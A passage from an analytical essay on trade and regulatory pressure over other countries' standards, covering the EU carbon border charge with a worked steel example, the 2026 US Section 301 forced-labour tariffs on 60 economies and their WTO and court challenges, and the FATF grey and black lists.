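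In 1998 the Appellate Body left open whether a country can use the conservation exception to protect animals that live entirely in another country's waters. The New Zealand case also raises this question, because Māui dolphins, unlike sea turtles, never swim through American waters. If the United States banned the fish and New Zealand complained to the WTO, a panel might have to decide it. Even then the United States could prevent a final answer by appealing to the empty Appellate Body.

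In July 2026 the Court of International Trade declined to block the New Zealand imports for now but refused to dismiss the case (McLoone, 2026, *No Block On NZ Fish Imports, But Trade Court Case Continues*). NMFS has some freedom to consider foreign governments' resources and circumstances, as the shrimp rulings require, but the court can overrule it if it goes beyond what the statute permits. If a court order again led to unequal treatment of exporting countries, the United States would be responsible under WTO law, as it was for the four-month deadline on shrimp.

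## The European Union's carbon charge on imports

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) makes importers pay for the carbon dioxide that producers emitted in making certain goods, whereas the original American ban kept out trawled shrimp from uncertified countries. CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Iron and steel made up 69 percent of the covered imports by weight, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*.

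The EU already charges its own steel mills for carbon dioxide through its Emissions Trading System (ETS). A mill must hand over one allowance for each tonne it emits. It receives some allowances free and buys the rest. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) explains that this expense can put European mills at a disadvantage against mills in countries with no comparable carbon price. The EU may then make less steel and import more, which moves emissions abroad. Economists call this shift carbon leakage.

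### An offset instead of a sanction

An offset removes a price advantage, while a sanction imposes a loss to change someone's conduct. A countervailing duty, capped at the amount of the subsidy, is an offset. Canada's retaliation over Brazil's aircraft subsidies was a sanction, because it was meant to make Brazil withdraw them.

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) serves mainly to offset the carbon price that European producers pay. The charge depends on that price and on the emissions from making the imported goods. A foreign government need not change any law, and its exporters can keep selling to Europe as long as importers pay the charge. A mill that cuts its emissions lowers the charge on its steel even if its government does nothing.

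The charge addresses the complaint about price and, in part, the complaint about harm across borders. It also avoids much of the baseline problem in the American proposal of 2020, because carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted. But the charge applies only to goods sold in Europe. A company with one clean mill and one dirty mill could send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere, lowering its charge without reducing emissions.

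### The charge on one tonne of steel

Suppose an importer brought in a tonne of hot-rolled coil, a basic form of sheet steel, in August 2026. The blast-furnace mill that made it had verified emissions of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel (an invented figure).

The importer first gets a deduction to match the free allowances that European mills receive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets the benchmark for this coil at 1.370 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the steel came from a blast furnace, 0.481 if it came from iron reduced with natural gas, and 0.072 if it came from melted scrap. In 2026 the importer may deduct 97.5 percent of the benchmark, according to the Indian consultancy GreenSutra's *What is the CBAM mark-up on steel default values?* For blast-furnace coil, the deduction is 1.336 tonnes, which leaves 0.664 tonnes to pay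 for.

One certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide and costs €82.32 for imports from July to September 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*. The importer therefore owes €54.68, probably less than a tenth of what the coil cost.

This figure relies on two simplifications. With verified data, the deduction is the sum of benchmarks for each stage from iron to finished coil, though the total should be close to 1.370 for a mill that does every stage itself. The calculation also assumes that the EU makes no across-the-board cut to free allowances. The factor that sets this cut was 100 percent, meaning no cut, until 2025, but OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* reported that the 2026 to 2030 factor was not yet known. A factor of 90 percent would add €11 to the charge.

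According to Mondaq, the importer can also deduct a carbon price that the producer has "effectively paid" abroad. If the mill's own government collected €10 of carbon tax on this tonne of steel, the importer would owe €44.68.

An importer without verified data must use a default value for the country of origin. India's default for this coil is 4.28 tonnes, and a 10 percent mark-up raises it to 4.71, according to GreenSutra's *What default values apply to Indian steel exports under CBAM?* Even with the largest of the three benchmark deductions, the importer would owe about €278.

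| One tonne of hot-rolled coil at €82.32 per certificate | Emissions counted | Deduction for free allowances | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified emissions | 2.00 t | 1.336 t | €54.68 |
| Verified emissions, €10 carbon tax paid abroad | 2.00 t | 1.336 t | €44.68 |
| Indian default value | 4.71 t | at most 1.336 t | at least €278 |
| Verified emissions, 2034 rules | 2.00 t | none | €164.64 |

The last row shows how much the free allowances matter. The EU is phasing them out, and from 2034 importers will get no deduction for them.

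The mark-up, the part of the charge that most resembles a penalty, rises to 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028. According to the National Law Review, the EU added it because individual plants differ from their national average. Without it, a mill dirtier than average would have little reason to report its emissions. But an importer buying from a clean mill that cannot prove its emissions pays far more than the European carbon cost. Before the default values were final, coil importers estimated charges near €300 a tonne on those values and €30 to €60 with real data from cleaner Asian mills, according to EUROMETAL's *CBAM default-value cost seen nearing €300/t, importers warn*.

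### What importers owe, and when

Importers have been liable for the charge since 1 January 2026, but none has paid it yet. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. By 30 September 2027, importers must declare the emissions in their 2026 imports and buy and surrender certificates to cover them. From 2027, they must also hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half of the emissions in that year's imports so far.

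The EU simplified the rules just before the charge began. According to ICAP, a partnership of governments with an interest in carbon markets, importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year have been exempt since 20 October 2025, though the exemption does not apply to hydrogen or electricity. The earlier exemption covered only consignments worth up to €150. The Council of the EU justified the change by noting that a small share of importers accounts for the vast majority of the emissions. Because the threshold applies to the importer, it favours no country by name.

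According to a statement published by EACCNY, a European-American business group, the Council also wants to extend the charge to more products and close loopholes, and must negotiate this with the European Parliament. The current list omits some finished goods. A European manufacturer pays more for imported steel because of the charge, while a foreign rival can use the same steel in an unlisted machine and ship it to Europe without paying the charge.

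### European producers and the same carbon price

The EU meets the own-compliance condition more fully than the United States did in the labour and shrimp cases, because what European producers pay determines what importers pay. A European mill that emitted 2 tonnes per tonne of coil would also have to pay for roughly 0.664 tonnes. The certificate price is the weighted average auction price of ETS allowances, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. If the EU relaxes its own carbon market, the charge on imports therefore falls. Allowances peaked at over €92 in January 2026, then fell when the Commission signalled that it would revise the ETS, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*. Importers benefited through a first-quarter certificate price of €75.36.

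Steel made with natural gas may be an exception. The European Commission found that under the ordinary ETS benchmark, which treats gas-reduced iron like iron from a blast furnace, imports of this steel would get a deduction larger than their emissions. Importers would have paid nothing for it, but would still have paid for scrap-based steel with lower emissions. The Commission therefore created a lower benchmark for imports. Importers now pay more for the steel with higher emissions, but a European plant using the same gas-based process is better off than its foreign competitor if it still receives free allowances under the more generous benchmark. The same regulation rules out more favourable treatment for European goods.

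### Countries that regulate instead of charging

The like treatment condition is harder to judge. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* says the charge discriminates between countries, because the price of the same input depends on emissions in the country of origin. That is a fair description of charges based on default values. With verified data, however, two equally clean mills in different countries face the same charge before any deduction for carbon prices paid at home. An Indian mill can therefore avoid being charged at its country's average, an option that the American shrimp ban of 1996 did not give individual boats.

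A harder case arises when one country taxes carbon and another regulates it. Suppose two mills each emit 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel coil. The first pays a carbon tax of €40 per tonne of coil and changes nothing. The second pays no tax, but its government orders it to install equipment that costs €40 per tonne of coil and cuts its emissions to 1.8 tonnes. The importer owes €14.68 per tonne on the first mill's coil and €38.22 on the second's. Both mills have borne the same cost, but the coil from the mill that cut its emissions faces the higher charge.

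The EU can reply that European mills must also obey pollution rules and cannot subtract the cost from their ETS bill. Crediting the second mill for its equipment would give it a benefit that its European competitors lack. Officials would also have to put a value on each country's regulation, which was one of the main difficulties with treating weak environmental law as a subsidy. These arguments work well if the charge is meant to offset a difference in carbon prices. They are less convincing if it is meant to cut emissions worldwide, which the European Parliament's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* gives as the ultimate aim, because the mill rewarded in the example is the one that cut nothing.

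### Do poorer countries owe less?

Down To Earth's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* reports that many critics say the charge violates the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under this principle, from the 1992 United Nations climate treaty, all countries should protect the climate, but rich ones should take the lead. Rich countries caused much of the warming while they industrialised, and they can more easily afford cleaner mills. CBAM charges importers the same per tonne of carbon dioxide for steel from a poorer country, such as Vietnam, as for steel from a rich one, such as Japan.

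A lower rate for poorer countries would restore the price advantage the charge is meant to remove. It could also help a dirty mill in a poorer country take business away from a cleaner one in a richer country. The claim that poorer countries owe less is a better argument for giving them the revenue than for lowering their rate. The EU could charge the full rate on Vietnamese steel and give the revenue to Vietnam's government. Vietnamese mills would still gain by cutting emissions, and Vietnam would not pay into a European budget. CBAM contains no such refund, although an exporting country's government can get a similar result by taxing the carbon itself.

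Poorer countries also complain about measurement, and this complaint is harder to answer. IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute, estimates that Vietnam's default value leads to a charge of about €87 to €150 per tonne of flat-rolled steel. CBAM covers only 0.7 percent of Vietnam's exports, but about 20 percent of its steel exports go to the EU. To avoid the default, a producer needs reliable systems for monitoring and verifying emissions, and may have to persuade its suppliers to install them too. In the example above, verified data was worth more than €220 per tonne of steel, far more than the carbon charge.

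The default values have also contained mistakes. While consolidating its tables in a hurry, the Commission left out some values for Albania, Gabon, Guatemala, Liberia, New Caledonia, Zambia and Zimbabwe. A general value at least as high applied in place of each missing one. The Commission corrected the tables retroactively in July 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU law. No importer had yet bought a certificate, but some may already have chosen suppliers using the wrong figures.

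### Special terms for large partners

The United States has no national carbon price, so its exporters have little to deduct from the charge. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Commission noted American concerns about small and medium-sized businesses and promised to work on "additional flexibilities" in CBAM. If these flexibilities favoured only American goods, the EU would be treating equally dirty steel differently because of its origin. India guarded against this in its trade agreement with the EU, concluded in January 2026, in which the EU promised India any flexibility it gives another country. Countries without such a clause would have to rely on the most-favoured-nation rule, and therefore on WTO dispute settlement.

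### Russia's case at the WTO

On 19 May 2025, Russia asked the EU for consultations. Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns* reports that the complaint covers the default values, the method for calculating emissions and the verification rules, among other things. TASS's *Russia appeals to WTO to resolve dispute over EU carbon regulations* reports that the Russian economy ministry calls CBAM a misuse of "the green agenda" to give European producers an artificial advantage. The ministry alleges breaches of the most-favoured-nation rule, national treatment and the EU's tariff bindings.

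The tariff claim depends partly on whether the law, like economics, treats CBAM as an offset. The GATT allows a member to charge an import the equivalent of an internal tax on the like domestic product, even if the charge exceeds the member's tariff binding. But the ETS puts a price on a mill's emissions rather than its steel, and it is unsettled whether that cost qualifies as such a tax. If it does not, the EU will probably need the defence in Article XX.

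Russia also claims that free ETS allowances are an export subsidy. The EU gives extra free allowances to industries at risk of carbon leakage, and its measure of that risk counts both exports and imports, so exporting more can help an industry qualify. This still looks like the weaker claim, because an export subsidy must depend on exporting, and an industry that exports little could qualify if it faces heavy competition from imports.

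The EU refused consultations with Russia because of its war against Ukraine, and objected to a panel on 24 July 2026. It told other WTO members that CBAM is a climate measure "designed in a non-discriminatory and even-handed manner", according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), but declined Russia's request to discuss the details. The WTO established the panel on 25 September.

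India and 17 other members, including China, Brazil and the United States, have joined as third parties, according to Financial Express' *India joins Russia-EU CBAM dispute to protect exporers' interests*. They can present their views, but a panel might not rule on the carbon charge. The EU maintains that it has effectively suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its security, and the panel could decide the case on that ground alone. The losing side could also appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

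### Have other states begun to price carbon?

The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon. In the steel example, a €10 tax moves €10 from the EU to the exporting country without raising the total that the mill and the importer pay. The incentive is weaker when a mill also sells outside Europe, because a national tax normally applies to all of its steel. A Vietnamese mill that sold 20 percent of its output to Europe would pay the tax on every tonne, but its European customers could claim the deduction only on that 20 percent.

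Türkiye offers the most suggestive evidence. According to Dünya, it was the EU's second-largest supplier of covered goods by weight in 2023–2025, after Ukraine. Its government published a plan for adapting to EU climate policy in July 2021, the month the Commission proposed CBAM. In July 2025, Türkiye passed a climate law that provides for its own emissions trading system. The timing and the stated purpose point to European influence, although the plan responded to EU climate policy as a whole rather than to CBAM alone.

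CBAM's influence on China is less clear. In March 2025 China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which CBAM covers. But it had listed steel for inclusion in 2016, five years before the EU's proposal, so the charge may have affected the timing more than the decision. China also gave its mills nearly all their allowances free at first, and the EU deducts only a carbon price that a producer has effectively paid.

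The United Kingdom will introduce its own border charge in 2027. Its indicative rates imply a much lower cost than the EU's, according to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026). Britain already had a carbon price, so its new charge is evidence that border charges are spreading, but little evidence about carbon pricing itself.

Companies have responded more visibly than legislatures. S&P Global describes a growing business in helping steel suppliers measure and report their emissions. But Asian suppliers told S&P Global that European steel quotas constrained their exports more immediately than the carbon charge did, so it will be hard to isolate the charge's effect from trade figures alone.

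## Tariffs on 60 economies for not banning forced-labour goods

In July 2026 the United States imposed an extra tariff of 10 or 12.5 percent on most goods from 60 economies because their governments had not banned imports made with forced labour, or had not enforced a ban. These economies supply 99.4 percent of American imports, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). Unlike the EU's carbon charge, which depends on how a particular mill made its steel, the tariffs depend on whether the exporting country has and enforces such a ban.

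The tariffs apply to countries that do not ban imports made with forced labour, regardless of how much forced labour they have at home, so Norway and New Zealand are on the list along with China and Libya. A Norwegian firm that treats its workers well faces the tariff because Norway has no law against importing goods such as cotton picked under threat in another country.

### "Unreasonable" conduct under Section 301

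Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets USTR investigate a foreign government's conduct and respond with tariffs. Kelley Drye's *What You Need to Know About USTR’s New Section 301 Forced Labor* explains that the law covers breaches of US trade agreements and also conduct that is "unreasonable" and "burdens or restricts" US commerce. The 2026 tariffs rest on this second ground, so USTR did not have to show that any of the 60 governments had breached a trade agreement.

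The statute counts a "persistent pattern of conduct" that permits forced labour as unreasonable. The phrase most naturally describes a government that tolerates forced labour within its own borders. USTR also applied "unreasonable" to governments that allow imports of goods made with forced labour elsewhere. It argued that countries without import bans undermine the worldwide aim of ending forced labour, let firms that use it produce more cheaply, reduce the profits of firms that do not, and help forced-labour goods get around existing bans.

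USTR found a burden on US commerce because American producers must compete with forced-labour goods at home and abroad. It added that these products push goods made without forced labour out of foreign markets and into the US market.

The statute requires an "act, policy, or practice", and it may seem odd to apply that phrase to the absence of a law. USTR cited as precedents investigations that had survived legal challenge in the 1990s, which concerned weak copyright and patent protection abroad. Edward Gresser, a former USTR official now at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think-tank, accepts that these precedents exist but doubts that they settle the matter, in his testimony at USTR's July hearing (*USTR “Section 301” Forced Labor Determinations Irreparably Flawed*, 2026).

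### From investigations to tariffs

USTR opened 60 investigations on 12 March 2026 and announced its findings on 2 June. It found that 54 economies had no import ban. The other six (Canada, Ecuador, the European Union, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan) had one but did not effectively enforce it.

The first group failed automatically, according to Mondaq (2026). For the six, USTR compared their seizures with American ones and checked for eight features of an effective ban, such as a public list of suspect companies. It faulted Canada for intercepting only 50 shipments and seizing two while the United States refused entry to 6,386. The EU had even less enforcement to report, because its regulation, adopted in 2024, would not apply until December 2027.

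USTR (2026) set the final rates on 23 July. The rate was 10 percent for 17 economies that had a ban, had promised one in a trade agreement with the United States, or, like the United Kingdom, had a partial regime. The EU, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland got special terms. The remaining 38 economies got 12.5 percent.

The notice imposing the tariffs runs to 431 pages, most of them lists of exempt goods, according to FreightWaves' *Importers sue over forced labor tariffs on 60 economies*. Steel, aluminium, copper, cars and timber are exempt because they already face separate national security tariffs. Canadian and Mexican goods that enter duty-free under the USMCA are also exempt, as are textiles under CAFTA-DR. USTR also exempted raw materials that American manufacturers might otherwise run short of, and products that the United States cannot grow or make in sufficient quantity.

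Exempting raw materials suits the American economy better than the campaign against forced labour. Gresser cites research by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, which suggests that forced labour in trade with rich countries is probably most common in producing raw materials for consumer goods. USTR can reply that the tariffs put pressure on governments whichever exports they cover.

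### What a country gains by adopting a ban

An importer owes $1.25 on a $10 shirt that would otherwise enter the United States duty-free if it comes from a country with no ban on forced-labour goods, and $1.00 if it comes from a country with one. At that rate, a country that sells the United States $10 billion of covered goods a year would save $250 million in annual duties by adopting a ban, with the savings shared between foreign exporters and their American customers. That is a large saving for a government that can qualify by issuing a short regulation.

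Between June and July, Honduras, India, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago adopted bans on forced-labour goods, and Jordan promised one. The tariff rates for all five fell from 12.5 to 10 percent.

A country that promises a ban still pays four-fifths of the tariff, and so far enacting the ban has not lowered the rate further. Cambodia qualified for 10 percent in June because it had promised a ban. On 1 July a regulation took effect that prohibits importing, using or supplying forced-labour goods and allows officials to suspend an offending importer's business, according to IELP Blog's *Governments Make Their Case Against Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (2026). Cambodia's rate stayed at 10 percent, the same as that of Jordan, which has only promised a ban. Some goods from 13 economies are also exempt as encouragement, so the total gain can exceed 2.5 percentage points, but some of those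 economies have only made commitments.

The measure does not clearly meet the release condition, because USTR has shown how to remove the first 2.5 points but not the other ten points. IELP Blog's *Will There Be Further Adjustments to the Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (2026) notes that Section 301 contains no procedure for lowering a tariff after a country reforms, and that courts may leave the matter to USTR. However, a presidential memorandum states that each tariff is "only for the purpose of obtaining the elimination" of the practice, so it would be arbitrary to keep the tariff once the practice had ended. The post tentatively suggests that courts would intervene.

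Canada may be the first test case. It introduced a bill in June to strengthen its ban, and if the new law matched the American one, the case for keeping any tariff would be weak. But USTR would still have to find that Canada enforced the law effectively. Seizures are a poor measure of enforcement, because the United States imports far more than Canada and a country whose importers obeyed the ban would have little to seize. Canada therefore could not be sure of meeting the American standard, and Mexico faced a similar uncertainty in the tuna dispute.

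### Unequal rates for similar countries

For most economies, the new duty is added to the ordinary tariff. FreightWaves explains that for the EU and Taiwan, the combined rate is 10 percent or the ordinary tariff, whichever is higher. Japan, South Korea and Switzerland have the same arrangement at 12.5 percent. The table shows the total for two covered goods, one with an ordinary tariff of 4 percent and one with 16 percent, which is typical of some clothing.

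| Exporting economy | Import ban, according to USTR | Total duty if the ordinary tariff is 4% | Total duty if the ordinary tariff is 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, but unenforced | 10% | 16% |
| Japan | No | 12.5% | 16% |
| India | Yes, adopted in 2026 | 14% | 26% |
| Vietnam | No | 16.5% | 28.5% |

Neither Japan nor Vietnam has a ban, yet the Japanese clothing in the last column faces no extra duty while the Vietnamese clothing faces 12.5 percent. India adopted a ban, but its goods are still charged more than Japan's on any covered product with an ordinary tariff above 2.5 percent. The special terms seem to come from earlier trade deals. In its comments to USTR, Japan cited its July 2025 agreement with the United States and asked USTR to recognise how it had carried out that agreement. Such deals may be good reasons for a lower tariff, but they have no obvious connection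 with forced labour, so the measure fails the condition of like treatment.

USTR investigated only the 60 largest trading partners, so a smaller partner with no ban avoids these tariffs. In June 2026 American customs officials began detaining copper from Serbia and clothing from Jordan on suspicion of forced labour. Serbia is not among the 60, and Jordan's tariff fell the next month. *Can Tariffs Actually Reduce Forced Labor?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that Iraq and Libya, which have some of the highest estimated rates of forced labour, face tariffs over their import policy but get no incentive to help the people forced to work there.

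### The tariffs they replaced

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump could not use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs, which had included a baseline of 10 percent on most countries. Within hours he imposed a 10 percent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs for up to 150 days. The forced-labour investigations began three weeks later, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said he aimed to finish them before the Section 122 tariff expired, according to CBS News' *Trump administration launches new forced labor investigations into dozens of countries*. The new duties took effect when that tariff expired, at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July.

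In May the Court of International Trade ruled that the temporary tariffs were unlawful too, but limited its ruling to two importers and Washington state (NPR's *Trade court strikes down a second round of Trump tariffs* (2026)). An appeals court suspended that ruling, and the government kept collecting the tariffs.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in February that other tariff laws, including Section 301, would leave revenue "virtually unchanged" in 2026. The law firm Steptoe (2026) found that the government had largely kept the earlier tariffs' exemptions and their rules for combining with other duties. A separate inquiry into 60 countries' customs laws is unlikely to have led to nearly the same tariff by chance.

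*The USTR Section 301 Forced Labor Investigation*, from the newsletter Rules of the Chain, accepts all this but argues that a convenient motive does not make a policy unlawful or bad. American unions had long wanted something similar, and the AFL-CIO petitioned USTR in 2004 and 2006 to use Section 301 over workers' rights in China. The first Trump administration had also secured promises of import bans from Canada and Mexico in the USMCA.

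The reply is fair but incomplete, because the revenue motive affects how the United States is likely to treat a country that complies. Gresser estimates that the duties cost American buyers about $100 billion a year, much of which presumably goes to the Treasury. The United States would lose that revenue if all 60 governments enforced good bans and the tariffs ended. A government that wanted only the bans would welcome this result and would have good reason to say exactly what a country must do to have its tariff removed.

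### The American ban and prison labour

The United States has the law it demands of others. Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which Vandenberg (2021) quoted to the Senate, bars goods made "wholly or in part in any foreign country" by convict or forced labour. Customs officials enforce it mainly with withhold release orders, which detain suspect goods at the border. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 went further by presuming that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise.

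USTR calls the United States the only country that effectively enforces such a ban. Desiree LeClercq, a former USTR labour official, disputes this in IELP Blog's *The Section 301 Forced Labor Import Ban Report* (2026). USTR counted 55 active withhold release orders, but the Uyghur law has superseded at least four of them. Members of Congress from both parties have complained of weak enforcement, particularly against Xinjiang cotton. She also points out a tension in USTR's argument, which depends both on American enforcement being effective and on forced-labour goods still flooding the American market.

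Gresser reports that the value of goods blocked by customs fell from $1.75 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $160 million in 2025, and was $70 million in the first nine months of 2026. The drop in 2025 could mean that importers had stopped buying suspect goods, but it could equally mean that officials had stopped looking as hard. USTR would probably not accept the first explanation from another country, since it held Canada's low count against Canada.

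Section 307 bars imports of goods made by convicts abroad but does not apply to goods that prisoners in the United States make for sale. An American advisory panel concluded that the United States could not ratify the ILO's convention on forced labour without changing its law, because the convention restricts private profit from prisoners' work and states hire companies to run prisons. LeClercq adds that people in privately run immigration detention "volunteer" to work for $1 a day.

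Forced labour in the United States also occurs outside prisons. Gresser describes a company that supplied migrant workers to onion and blueberry farms in Georgia from 2015 to 2020, confiscated their passports, withheld wages and threatened violence. Prosecutors put its profits at about $200 million. The last of 24 sentencings took place ten days after USTR announced its findings. The case shows that forced labour exists in an American export industry, though American officials did prosecute it.

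Whether the United States meets the condition of complying with its own standard depends on how broadly that standard is defined. It complies better than most of the 60 economies if the standard is having and using an import ban. But if the standard is keeping forced-labour goods out of trade altogether, the American ban falls short of the European one, which also forbids exporting them. USTR invoked this broader aim when it called the elimination of forced labour universal, so it cannot easily judge the United States by the narrower standard.

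### The economic case

The best argument for the measure is that it limits diversion. If only the United States bans forced-labour cotton, the growers can sell it elsewhere, perhaps to a clothing factory that ships its shirts to the United States. Customs officials can rarely trace the fibre. Each additional country that bans the cotton leaves the growers with fewer customers, and if most importing countries ban it, the growers lose much of their reason to use forced labour. USTR's case studies of cotton and polysilicon follow inputs through third countries into the American market, and LeClercq considers them among the strongest parts of its findings.

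The evidence of harm to American producers is much weaker. In the findings, Gresser could find no example of a verified forced-labour shipment entering any of the 60 economies. He also questions whether forced labour lowers prices, since the Georgia onions and berries seem to have sold at normal prices while the criminals kept the savings.

USTR did offer one figure. Citing a study by the research organisation RAND, it said that checking supply chains costs American companies the equivalent of a 2.5 percent tariff. LeClercq says the study measured the total reduction in imports caused by the Uyghur law, not the cost of checking supply chains. Even if USTR had read the study correctly, a disadvantage of 2.5 percent would not by itself justify a tariff four or five times as large.

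Nobody knows how much trade there is in goods made with forced labour. The ILO estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, and that forced labour in industry and agriculture generated annual profits of about $40 billion. Gresser compares these profits with $30 trillion of output in those sectors and concludes that the problem is relatively small. The comparison understates the problem, because profits are only part of the value of what such firms sell. LeClercq cites an estimate of $196.6 billion in American imports "at risk" of forced labour. That figure is probably too high, because many goods in a risky category are made without forced labour.

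The tariff also treats goods from the same country alike, whether or not they were made with forced labour. Burlap & Barrel, a New York spice importer, buys only from suppliers that meet labour standards, yet it expects to pay nearly $14,000 on five shipments worth about $124,000. The footwear trade group FDRA (2026) complains that the tariffs penalise firms that have invested in checking their suppliers. An order against one producer's goods, like the sanctions on single Mexican factories under the USMCA, would at least reward a producer for ending its use of forced labour.

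### WTO law and the panel of 2000

The tariffs almost certainly break the GATT's basic rules. The United States already charges close to its bound rates on most goods, so adding another 10 percent takes many tariffs over the limit. Charging Japan and Vietnam different rates also violates the most-favoured-nation rule.

A WTO panel examined Section 301 itself after a complaint by the European Communities, and WTO members adopted its report in January 2000. Members have promised to let the WTO decide whether another member has broken WTO agreements. Section 301 set deadlines by which USTR had to reach its own conclusion, even if a WTO case was still under way. The panel thought this wording would, on its own, breach that promise. It found the law consistent with WTO rules because the US government had undertaken to wait for WTO rulings, and warned that this conclusion would no longer hold if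 the United States broke that undertaking.

This ruling largely does not apply to the forced-labour findings, because the United States did not accuse any economy of breaching a WTO agreement. No WTO agreement requires a ban on importing forced-labour goods. The United States therefore avoided the question of who may judge a breach, but it also cannot defend the tariffs as retaliation for one. It would instead need to justify them under Article XX of the GATT.

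Forced labour plainly raises a question of public morals. The United States used the public morals exception to defend its 2018 tariffs on China, which also rested on Section 301, and lost in 2020 because it had not shown how duties on the goods it had chosen served the moral aim. It would face the same difficulty in defending tariffs on Norwegian fish caught without forced labour. The separate exception for prison labour covers only goods made by prisoners. Even if the tariffs fell within an exception, the shrimp rulings would require the United States to apply them without arbitrary discrimination, and the rates for India and Japan would be hard to explain.

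Brazil's WTO complaint could put these arguments to a panel, though not necessarily to a final ruling.

### Lawsuits, new laws and further tariffs

Burlap & Barrel and the toy company Learning Resources sued in the Court of International Trade on the day the tariffs began. They argue that Section 301 requires a separate finding about each country, and that USTR chose the rates first and assembled the findings afterwards. USTR spent 133 days on all 60 economies, compared with more than seven months on China alone in 2017 and 2018. In its defence, USTR can cite two rounds of hearings and consultations with more than 45 governments. It also declared in its notice that the 60 tariffs are independent of one another, so a ruling against the tariff on one country need not end the others.

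Twenty-five Democrat-led states have also sued, according to Mint's *Trump's 'forced labour' tariffs face legal scrutiny*. Judges heard the small businesses' case on 30 September, and the businesses were still filing arguments three weeks later (Moroses, 2026, *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, responded that China has always opposed forced labour and has laws to prevent it. A country that retaliated would risk losing the lower rate and the exemptions, which USTR controls. Many governments have chosen to change their laws instead. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, which supports the tariffs, credits them with recent steps in Taiwan and South Africa. Anti-trafficking groups acknowledge in the Human Trafficking Legal Center's *CSO Statement on Proposed Section 301 Forced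 Labor Tariffs* that many of the countries moving towards import bans acted under American pressure.

The threat probably produced new laws. Cambodia issued its regulation less than seven weeks after meeting American officials in Washington, and says it took their observations into account. There is little evidence yet on whether these laws have kept out any forced-labour goods or freed anyone.

The United States may soon use lax standards to justify more tariffs. On 11 March, the day before it opened the forced-labour cases, USTR began investigating 16 economies for "structural excess capacity", meaning factories that can make more than their markets need. It listed weak environmental and labour protection among the causes, according to Mondaq's *New Section 301 Investigations, IEEPA Tariff Refund Developments And Legal Challenges* (2026). USTR issued 14 reports from the investigation in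 late November, according to IELP Blog. Section 301 tariffs need neither the agreement of WTO members nor a finding of a subsidy, unlike the duties in the 2020 proposal on environmental law.

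## Blacklists for weak money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) penalises countries whose controls on money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income) are weak across the whole economy. It does this by publicly naming countries whose controls it judges seriously deficient, rather than through tariffs or import bans. Foreign banks may then become warier of payments to and from those countries.

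The main complaint against listed countries is that their weak controls cause harm across borders. If a country lets people register companies without revealing who owns them, a corrupt official on another continent can use one to hide stolen money. To list a country, FATF does not have to show that anyone gained a price advantage or that the country broke a treaty. A listed country also has little to challenge under trade law, because no government has raised a tariff on its goods.

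### Common standards and evaluation by peers

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. FATF's 40 recommendations cover matters such as how banks check their customers and how officials can find out who owns a company. FATF therefore has a common threshold, which the 2020 American proposal on environmental law left undefined.

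In FATF's mutual evaluations, experts from other countries review a country's laws and how well they work. The Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains that the evaluators rate the laws against each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. They also rate the country's results on 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. If labour standards were rated this way, a country like Guatemala, with a demanding labour code that courts did not enforce, would do well on its laws and badly on its results.

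A team of about five experts visits the country for roughly ten working days, according to Lagarda and Verastegui. At least 27 weeks then pass before FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting. Meanwhile, the country comments on the findings and meets the evaluators to settle disagreements. The plenary decides the final text and must keep it consistent with other evaluations. Countries that faced the American shrimp ban in 1996 had no comparable hearing. Both systems use jurisdictional certification, and one proposal for AI regulation is modeled on FATF.

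### From a published list to a delayed payment

FATF publishes two lists. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix serious deficiencies within agreed periods, and the blacklist names those it considers most dangerous. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), the blacklist consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to require closer checks on dealings with Myanmar and to take stronger measures against Iran and North Korea. It calls the stronger measures "countermeasures", but they don't have to respond to a breach, as countermeasures in trade law do.

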